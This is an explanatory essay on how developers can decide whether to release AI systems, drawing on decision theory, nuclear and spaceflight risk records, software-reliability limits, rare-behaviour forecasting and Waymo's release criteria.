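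The multiplicative formula has only one K, so either every pair of harms is worse together or every pair overlaps. A more flexible form allows some pairs to be worse together while others overlap, but it needs more judgements. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem used this form to model how 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings with different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel. The model needed eight constants for these three factors. Yntema and Klem compared it with each pilot's choices between 40 pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory.

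Even a single harm needs a suitable scale, because people care about more than the average loss. As Keeney noted in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976), most people would rather lose half the fish in a stream for certain than take an equal chance of losing all or none. In the earlier table, a company would choose B instead of A if it treated a $1 billion attack as more than 25% worse than its cost in dollars.

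### When nobody can give a probability

Expected loss also requires probabilities, which may be impossible to justify for a new kind of misuse. Two well-known rules don't use probabilities. The table shows invented gains and losses in millions of dollars.

| Option | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +60 | −100 | 100 |
| Staged release | +30 | −20 | 30 |
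| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The *worst-case rule* is to choose the option whose worst result is the least bad, which here means waiting. The *minimax-regret rule* is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a result and the best one available in the same circumstances. Waiting when the safeguards would have held misses a gain of 60, so its regret is 60. Under this rule, the choice is a staged release. If the probabilities were known, minimising expected loss would mean full release if the chance of failure were below about 27%, a staged release between 27% and 60%, and waiting above that.

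The main objection to the worst-case rule is that it considers only each option's worst result. If a successful staged release gained $30 billion instead of $30 million, the rule would still favour waiting. Its choice also depends heavily on which disasters the table includes. If waiting could leave customers open to a $150 million attack that the system would have stopped, the rule would favour a staged release instead. The rule makes most sense when the worst result is irreversible and the possible gain is modest.

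Minimax regret takes missed gains into account, but adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the company could also publish the model's parameters, gaining 150 if the safeguards hold and losing 400 if they fail. The largest regret from publication is 400, higher than for any other option, so the rule rejects it. However, the best possible gain is now 150, which raises the largest regret of a staged release to 120, while that of full release stays at 100. The rule now selects full release, although the gains and losses from full and staged release haven't changed.

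A range of probabilities is often easier to defend than a single figure or no figure at all. If experts agree that the chance of failure is between 5% and 40%, the company can compare the options at 40%, the least favourable end. Full release then has an expected loss of 4, a staged release has an expected gain of 10, and waiting has an expected value of zero, so the staged release is the best option. The method is only as reliable as the range, and a range from 0% to 100% gives the same answer as the worst-case rule.

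### Ten acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one

Gates on separate risks do not limit the total. Suppose a developer accepts any risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model poses ten such risks, each with a chance of 0.8 in 10,000. All ten pass. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

1 − (1 − 0.00008)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0008

That is about 8 in 10,000, eight times the limit for a single risk. Dependence can lower this figure, to as little as 0.8 in 10,000 if the ten catastrophes always occur together, but cannot raise it above 8 in 10,000.

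Separate gates also make it easier to pass by dividing risks finely. A cyberattack risk of 3 in 10,000 fails as one item, but if it is split into attacks on banks, hospitals, power stations and water supplies, at 0.75 in 10,000 each, all four pass.

One remedy is to give each risk a share of a fixed total, as British aviation regulators did when they divided their accident budget among a hundred failure conditions. Limiting only the total is more flexible, because a developer can use more of the budget on a risk that is expensive to reduce. Each severe risk may still need its own limit, so that no single risk can use up the whole budget.

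### A nuclear rule that depends on existing risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a rule that weighs total risk and added risk together. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to licensed nuclear plants, such as removing a piece of backup equipment. The operator estimates the *core damage frequency*, or how often accidents would severely damage the reactor core, and how much the change would increase that frequency.

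| Increase per reactor per year | Plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 | Plant's total is above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers the change | The NRC considers it, but if the total is far above the line, the focus should be on reducing risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers the change | The NRC does not consider it |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Not normally considered | Not normally considered |

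An increase of 5 in a million can therefore be acceptable at one plant and unacceptable at another, which would be impossible under a limit on the increase alone. A change must also satisfy a second set of limits, ten times stricter, on accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early.

The totals include hazards such as fires, floods and earthquakes. The NRC warns that some of these estimates are deliberately pessimistic and others may be too optimistic, so operators have to understand how the total was reached. It also expects them to track the cumulative effect of changes, since many small increases in risk could otherwise add up unnoticed. Besides meeting the numerical limits, the plant must keep several layers of protection.

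The lines between the regions are "intentionally blurry", which leaves the NRC some discretion. But when operators approve their own changes, they cannot accept a figure above the guideline. If they still want to proceed, they have to send the case to the NRC. This is a useful precedent for AI developers, who usually approve their own releases.

A developer could use the same structure for updates. A new tool that slightly raised the chance of a cyberattack might be acceptable for a low-risk model but not for one already near its limit. As with aviation's numerical limits, the obstacle is that nobody can estimate an AI model's yearly risk to within a few parts in a million. Coarser limits, set in per cent or in broad bands, would be more realistic.

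The NRC announced the current version of the guide in January 2018. The NRC is now overhauling its regulations, including those on reactor licensing in a 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, so the guide may change too.

### Should one unacceptable risk block a very useful system?

Under a strict gate, neither a large benefit nor a reduction in other risks can make up for one unacceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues left open whether AI developers should decide this way.

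Suppose a medical model would save 200 lives a year but add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that someone uses it in an attack that kills 100,000 people. That chance amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, so releasing the model would save an expected 100 lives a year overall. A gate that caps the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 10,000 would still block it. Supporters of the trade-off can fairly object that patients would die because of the gate, and that their deaths are no less real because they are spread across many hospitals.

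One reason for the gate is that the estimates may be wrong. If the true chance of an attack is three times the estimate, release causes a net loss of 100 lives a year instead of saving 100, and an error that size would not be unusual. The developer also profits from the release, which gives it a reason to estimate the benefits generously. The people who die in an attack may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

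A gate also gives the developer a reason to look for a better option than full release or no release. For example, the developer might offer the model only to vetted hospitals, which might save 150 lives and reduce the chance of an attack to 1 in 20,000, or 5 expected deaths a year. This version would pass the gate and save 145 lives on balance, more than the full release.

Sometimes no such version exists, and applying the gate means losing the benefit. For severe and irreversible harm to outsiders, a developer deciding alone should still treat the gate as final, because its own estimates are the least trustworthy part of the argument. If it thinks the limit is wrong in a particular case, it can ask a regulator or another independent body for an exception, as a nuclear operator can. For mild or reversible harms, the case for a strict gate is much weaker, and allowing trade-offs will usually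 give better results.

### The risks of waiting

Waiting also carries risk if the system would prevent harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

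In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which corresponds to about 1,400 years of life. A failed one would kill everyone immediately, with probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

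A second model allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people keep dying. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much the best delay depends on the assumptions, including whether years of life further in the future count for less.

| Risk at the start | Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay, all years count equally | Best delay, future years discounted by 3% a year |
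|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | None | 142 years |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch |

With a 50% risk and no safety progress, a modest discount rate changes the answer from "launch immediately" to "never". Bostrom warns against fixating on the specific numbers and says a full judgement would have to include factors the paper leaves out. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to the point where the system could be launched and then pausing briefly, though he adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

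The paper's most prominent opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain and call for a global ban. Part of this disagreement is about the size of the risk. Even Bostrom's model, given a starting risk of 99%, favours waiting about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and never launching if it doesn't fall.

Another dispute is about whose lives should count. Bostrom's model includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all future generations. At current rates, about 62 million people die during a year's delay. If success would prevent all of those deaths, and every death counts equally, the delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for the present population of roughly 8.2 billion. If we also count future people numbering ten times the present population, a cut of about 0.07 points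 is enough. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that even very long delays can be best when future generations count.

The surgery comparison also has a weakness. A patient consents to an operation, whereas a developer that launched superintelligence would take the risk for everyone, including people who would refuse it.

The 97% cut-off doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, because it assumes a system that could extend people's lives by centuries. But comparing the gain from another month's delay with its cost works for any system. Suppose a replacement for systems A and B in the first table will arrive in three years. Another month of testing would reduce A's yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1.5%, saving about $15 million over the three years. The month costs about $3.3 million in lost net benefit, so the company should wait. For B, the same month would reduce the chance from 0.4% to 0.35%,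 saving about $1.5 million. It would cost $3 million, so further delay is not worthwhile.

Both calculations assume that nobody else releases a similar system in the meantime. If a rival did, customers would get much of the benefit anyway and attackers would have another tool, so waiting would forgo less benefit and prevent less harm.

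## How can the decision allow for failure modes nobody has thought of?

All the decision rules above apply only to risks that somebody has identified. An unknown failure mode adds nothing to the risk estimates, however likely it is. The record of similar technologies and how often tests turn up new failure modes can still give developers a rough idea of how much an assessment leaves out. Developers can also release a system in ways that limit the damage from a failure, whatever its cause.

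### Three ways to miss a risk

A risk assessment can miss a failure mode because nobody thought to list it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from biological weapons. Assessors might consider only what a model learned about biology in training, and miss the separate risk that a model able to read very long inputs could help with knowledge the user supplies.

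In other cases, people know about the failure mode but underestimate the danger, as NASA did before the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003. NASA knew that foam from the external fuel tank could damage the orbiter.

The assessment can also contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because their model ignored what one form of lithium would do. The fallout badly irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

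These problems need different remedies. A wider search can find unlisted failure modes, better data can correct a low rating, and an independent check can catch a mistake. Many failure modes are unlisted only because nobody has looked for them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack the system without a fixed list of risks. This makes the list of known failure modes longer, but it cannot show that it is complete.

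### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, argues that a complete list is impossible for some technologies, and that a major accident is then almost inevitable. Perrow developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It rests on two properties:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, for example because two systems share a pipe.
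- **Tight coupling:** one failure quickly leads to the next, which leaves little time to understand what is happening and step in.

A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three, so nobody can study them all in advance. If the system is tightly coupled, nobody can work out how the failures are combining once they have begun. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts and connections. In the earlier hospital example, patients missed their medicine because a monitor paused the AI agent at the wrong moment.

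The main reply comes from researchers who studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres. These organisations put safety first, have backups for people as well as equipment, and learn from small mistakes. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), Perrow still held that serious accidents in these systems follow from the nature of the system and are inevitable whatever practices the organisation adopts.

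Both sides could be right, because "inevitable" does not specify a rate. An inevitable accident might happen once in ten years or once in 10,000 years, and the decision whether to deploy depends on which.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares a 1975 study of reactor safety with the accidents that followed. The study predicted one accident with core melting per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, there had been three in about 15,000 years, or one per 5,000. The paper counts only Fukushima as a known risk. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl involved poor control-room instruments and operator errors that the study had left out. So the prediction was about right for the risks it covered, but about four times too low overall. The ratio is very rough because it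 is based on only three accidents, but it suggests that the risks an assessment leaves out can be larger than those it includes.

AI agents that use many tools and act faster than people can follow have both of Perrow's properties. In August 2026, the evaluator METR investigated a failure that involved many of OpenAI's agents acting together. Tests of one agent at a time could easily miss such a failure.

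### How far off NASA's estimates were

The Space Shuttle provides an unusually good record of predictions to compare with what was learned later. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, used 30 years of flights to reconstruct the risk at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight in 1981. Benjamin and colleagues compared the results with earlier estimates.

| Date of estimate | Method | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
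|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach with more data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Risk model of part of the system | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar to 1995, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full risk models, after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Looking back | Reconstruction for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The later estimates are for an improved Shuttle, so comparing them with the first flight would be unfair. The 1982 estimate doesn't have this problem, and it was too low by a factor of roughly 80 to 800. Using more data brought the 1983 estimate to within a factor of three.

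Benjamin and colleagues call the missing part "unknown and underappreciated" risk. They estimate that just before the Challenger disaster, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown then. They class the risks behind both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated, because NASA knew about the cold O-rings and the foam but earlier successes had made it overconfident. They think few unknown failure modes remained by the first flight, because much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively. A developer of a new kind of AI model cannot assume that so few remain.

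The risk did not fall steadily, either. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, as a workplace safety directive required, far more debris hit the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. An update made for a good reason can introduce a new danger, so an AI developer should repeat its assessment even after a change that seems unrelated to safety.

New rockets are also riskier in their early launches. Among rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. In the four families that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely, the risk halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed the cause of each failure after it occurred. This works only if people notice the failures and can tolerate them.

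#### Turning the record into a safety margin

Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large the unknown and underappreciated risk may be, as a multiple of the known risk. The last column of the table applies their figures to an acceptance limit of 1%.

| Conditions | Extra risk as a multiple of known risk | Highest known risk that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with a stable risk | 0 | 1% |
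| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | About 1 | 0.5% |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety comes first | About 2 | 0.33% |
| The same, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | About 4 | 0.2% |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule comes well before safety | Up to 9 | 0.1% |

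An AI company racing its rivals to release a new kind of model would belong in one of the last two rows. Most of the data come from spaceflight. Benjamin and colleagues offer the figures as a guide to typical sizes rather than a rule.

Using the multiples also requires a full assessment of the known risks, which rarely exists for general-purpose AI. Unknown risk must also fall along with known risk, which is a reasonable assumption when safety improvements are general. For example, after the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in space to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But if an AI developer blocks the exact wording of each known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), the known risk falls while the unknown risk stays the same, so the multiple should go up. A multiple is also useless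 if the known risk is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### What test results can show

Testing gives direct evidence about the system itself. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial has a chance *p* of failing, the probability of that result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a failure would have appeared at least 95% of the time. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure.

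This bound covers failure modes that nobody listed, as long as the testers would recognise them as failures. If testers check answers only for weapons instructions, they will pass an answer that recommends a fatal dose of medicine. Even a low bound can allow many failures, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures in a million uses.

When tests do reveal failures, the *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new failure mode. It is the number of failure modes seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Suppose 10,000 tests reveal many failure modes, 12 of them exactly once. The estimate is:

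12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

This is because a test picked at random from the 10,000 has a 12 in 10,000 chance of having shown a failure mode that no other test showed. The next test has about the same chance of showing a new one. At that rate, about 1,200 in a million uses would involve failure modes that testing had not revealed. The estimate does not measure how many different failure modes these would be, or how much harm they would do.

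If no failure mode appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero even though some risk would remain. A failure mode that affects 1 use in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but would then occur about ten times in a million uses.

#### How the assumptions break

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system doesn't change. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how testers sort failures into modes. If they count every variation as a separate failure mode, more modes appear only once, so the estimate goes up.

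A developer can easily overstate the number of independent trials. If it writes 100 prompts and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 results but perhaps little more information than 100 independent trials would give. The way people use a model can also change after release. Tests on office work are weak evidence of how the model will behave when a hospital connects it to patient records.

The assumptions do not hold for attackers, who search for prompts that work and share them. If only one prompt in a million triggers a failure, attackers can find that prompt and cause the failure every time.

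Even if people use the system the same way it was tested, deployment at scale can expose failures that testing missed. A test with 3,000 trials has a 99.7% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a million uses. In a billion uses, the same failure would happen about 1,000 times.

### Why testing cannot prove extreme safety

Software engineers had worked out the limits of testing by the early 1990s, when aircraft began to depend on complex programs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge should conclude from a period *t*₀ without failure. The chance that the program will run for a further period *t* without failure is:

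t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50%, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is 10%. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure. Someone with good reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

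Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem of unforeseen failures, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later fix improves reliability less. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any size. Retraining a model to correct one behaviour can do the same, so earlier test results may not apply to the retrained model.

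A good track record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If *n* previous products all met the standard, and there is no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will also meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models that met the standard, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not. The real risk may be higher, because the formula assumes the new product is similar to the old ones.

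In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, found that laboratory testing, like flying a fleet, is too slow to confirm the failure rates aviation requires. If a flight system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

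They also showed that testing cannot prove that backup programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail at the same moment about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are hard for every version. An AI developer that uses one language model to check another should expect the same problem.

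How much of this applies to AI depends on the acceptance limit. Tests can support a claim that a chatbot gives a harmful answer less than once in 10,000 ordinary uses, but not a claim of one catastrophe in a billion. The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated setting is realistic and whether the automatic checks judge the results correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since this varies with the system and the evidence.

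### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from each test. A prompt that a model refuses today may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for every test prompt, instead of recording only whether one attempt succeeded. Then they forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set:

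1. Convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The table shows how this works with invented figures.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful answer |
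|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000, or 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460, or 10⁻²·⁷ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60, or 10⁻¹·⁸ |

Between the two measured rows, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line means it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. A developer who saw only the first two rows might think the model was safe.

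The forecasts worked fairly well. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their main misuse tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

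An error by a factor of ten could still reverse a close decision. The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old, and no more than about 100,000 prompts for most forecasts. They did not cover changes in use or attackers who adapt to the model. Most importantly, somebody has to name a harmful behaviour before anyone can measure its probability, so the method helps with known but rare failure modes and not with ones nobody has listed.

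### When the risk argument is wrong

A very low estimate may say more about the argument behind it than about the danger. Ord and colleagues point out that a report on a possible catastrophe X gives its probability only on the assumption that the report's argument A is sound. The overall probability also has to include the case in which the argument is flawed (¬A):

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

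Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. The overall risk then depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in a million |
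| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues use the third row, where the overall risk is a thousand times the reported one. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total. If the reported risk were 10%, the same flaw would make almost no difference.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They suggest checking separately whether the background theory, the model built on it and the calculations are adequate. One safety argument for a US particle collider had about 30 steps. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

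Five years after the collider started running, other researchers found a flaw in that argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The argument's conclusion held despite the flaw, because the corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety cases, where the numbers are much less extreme. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the safety case has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is about 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. With a second, independent argument that was equally reliable, the chance that both are flawed would be 0.25%, and the overall risk would be about 0.35 in 10,000, within the limit.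 But if both arguments relied on the same test of the model's abilities, a flaw in that test could invalidate both.

### Comparing the responses

Developers can allow for failure modes they may have missed in several ways. Suppose a new AI service would be used a million times a day and has an unlisted failure mode that causes harm once in 10,000 uses. The developer would need three days to notice the problem and stop it.

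| Response | Harmful uses before the developer stops the problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 300 | |
| Safety margin | 300 if the system passes, 0 if it does not | Nobody knows how large the margin should be |
| Independent safeguard that stops nine in ten harms | 30 | It may fail for the same reason as the system |
| Exposure limited to 1% of the planned uses | 3 | Rarer failures may not appear until later |
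| Quick withdrawal, within half a day | 50 | It cannot undo harm that has already happened |
| Refusal to deploy | 0 | The benefits are lost too |

A safety margin, which the EU's Code of Practice also requires, affects which systems a developer releases but does not contain a failure after release. It is most useful when the developer has a good estimate of the known risk and a record of similar systems.

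Independent safeguards are most valuable when they work whatever the cause of the failure. For example, if a bank stops an AI agent from moving more than $1,000 a day, the loss is limited whether the agent misunderstands an instruction, obeys a criminal or fails in a way nobody has imagined. A filter that looks for known attacks would not protect against all of these failures.

Limiting exposure also reduces harm when nobody knows the cause of a failure. It may prevent less harm than the table suggests, because a developer that needs several complaints to notice a problem will take longer to notice it in a small release. If the earlier stages had no failures and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of a failure in the next stage if it has as many uses as all the earlier stages together, and a 91% chance if it has ten times as many. A developer that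 increases use tenfold after each stage without failures is therefore relying mainly on other evidence for its confidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines a phased rollout with a search for severe scenarios it has not yet encountered.

A developer has to consider whether it could reverse both the release and any harm that results. It can switch off a chat service within minutes, but it cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them, or make people forget how to build a weapon. If a release is hard to reverse, the developer needs stronger evidence before going ahead, because it will be less able to act on what it learns afterwards.

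If a single failure could be catastrophic, neither a small release nor a quick withdrawal is enough. The developer also needs safeguards that would contain the failure, and good evidence that they are independent. Without that evidence, it should not deploy. Campos and colleagues similarly say that, for known risks, a developer should put development on hold if it cannot reach the level of control that a model's capabilities require.

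Another option is to set a less strict requirement for the early part of a system's life. Littlewood and Strigini, who described this option in 2011, considered it legitimate as long as people discuss it openly as a question of what risk society will accept. The danger is that a developer will instead stretch weak evidence to make the system appear to meet the original requirement.

### Could unknown risks veto anything?

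One objection to allowing for unknown risks is that it could block every release, since any system might have a terrible flaw that nobody has imagined. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that very large dangers deserve attention even at low probabilities. It replies that the objection is not relevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That may be a fair answer about superintelligence, but it doesn't help with a spelling checker, for which nobody has claimed such a probability.

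Ord and colleagues give a more general reply, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't somehow destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Waiting to release an AI system could also have unforeseen bad effects, but the possibilities don't cancel out when there is a reason to expect more danger from one choice. Unlike a spelling checker, an agent that can run code on thousands of companies' computers could do great damage in many ways, even if nobody can say which one is likely.

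The margins suggested by Benjamin and colleagues are also limited. Even the largest multiplies the known risk by ten, so it can change the decision only for systems whose known risk is within a factor of ten of the limit. Under a limit of 1%, a system with a known risk of 0.05% would still pass.

The objection is strongest where the limit is extremely low, such as one catastrophe in a billion uses. No amount of testing could show that a complex AI system meets such a limit, and a single safety argument is unlikely to be reliable enough. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, these limitations may block release until the developer finds independent evidence or removes the dangerous ability. For other systems, anyone who wants to block a release because of unknown risks should be able to explain how serious harm could happen or point to a record of surprises in similar systems. They should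 also be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

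## How are driverless cars approved for release without a total score?

Waymo, which leads the US market for driverless taxis, checks each new version of its software against twelve acceptance criteria but does not add the results into a total. Senior staff weigh the results together to decide whether, where and how widely to release the software. The cars have a very good crash record on city streets, but they have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Outsiders cannot check the judgements behind those releases.

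### The twelve criteria

Waymo's own staff give the fullest account of the process in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from the definition of safety that the industry and its regulators currently use. The table groups the paper's criteria by what each one measures.

| What Waymo measures | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Hazards in the design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation (whether each requirement passes its test) |
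| Predicted crashes | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users |
| Conduct on the road | Compliance with road rules; impeded progress (stopping or slowing where the car should not) |
| Rare but severe harm | High severity assessment; conservative severity estimates (rating each software bug by its worst plausible result) |
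| Open and new problems | Risk management (resolving known risks by a deadline); field safety (monitoring cars in service) |

Three of these show how different the criteria are.

In **collision avoidance testing**, Waymo puts its software into simulated or staged conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light, and compares the result with a reference driver. One reference driver it uses is a model of an unimpaired human who is always watching the conflict, a stricter standard than the average driver. A scenario counts for the software if it avoids the crash or reduces the injuries better than the reference driver would, and against it otherwise. Waymo grades scenarios in groups, each with its own pass mark.

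Within a group, this rule is compensatory, meaning that better results in some scenarios can offset worse results in others. Suppose the software does better than the reference driver in 30 scenarios out of 100, equally well in 60 and worse in 10. The group's result is good, but the 10 worse results might all involve a child stepping into the road at dusk. Having separate groups for vehicles and for vulnerable road users reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

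**Predicted collision risk** is an estimate of crashes per million miles at each severity level. It combines real collisions with simulations of what could have happened in near misses, for example if a human tester had not taken over. Waymo compares the estimate with a human crash rate adjusted to the same conditions. Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the new release is worse than earlier ones, and how it handles particular kinds of encounter.

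**The high severity assessment** covers situations that could seriously injure someone. Reviewers ask how many of the foreseeable ones the tests include and how the software performs in them. They also judge how well Waymo is reducing the number of unknown severe scenarios, partly from how often new ones turn up. Suppose testing reveals 12 new severe scenarios in the first million miles, 5 in the second and 1 in the third. The falling rate suggests that few remain to be found in that kind of driving. The Good–Turing estimate uses the same logic. But the falling rate is weak evidence about other kinds of driving. When the cars start using freeways, the discovery rate should jump, and if it doesn't, the search may be too narrow.

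### Why Waymo does not calculate a total

Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of risks from diverse sources is "not currently achievable". No single method covers every kind of risk with enough confidence, so Waymo considers the results of many methods together, some numerical and some not.

The criteria would be difficult to add up. Some track whether staff have finished their work, and nobody can convert "95% of the planned hazard analyses are complete" into a number of injuries. For cybersecurity, Waymo may have little information on how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. The criterion on vulnerable road users draws on events from all the other criteria, so a sum would count some events twice.

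These are good reasons not to trust a total score today, but they don't rule out a partial one. Waymo already predicts collision rates by severity, and could in principle add up the expected injuries across crash types. Reviewers also score individual risks with a matrix of likelihood and severity, and can use a similar matrix for cybersecurity. These matrices have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere.

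### From method owners to the safety board

A release passes through three tiers of Waymo staff:

1. **Method owners.** Each method has an expert who runs it, proposes targets, and writes and presents a report on the release.
2. **The steering committee.** Senior leaders from technical and management functions review the reports and draft a recommendation.
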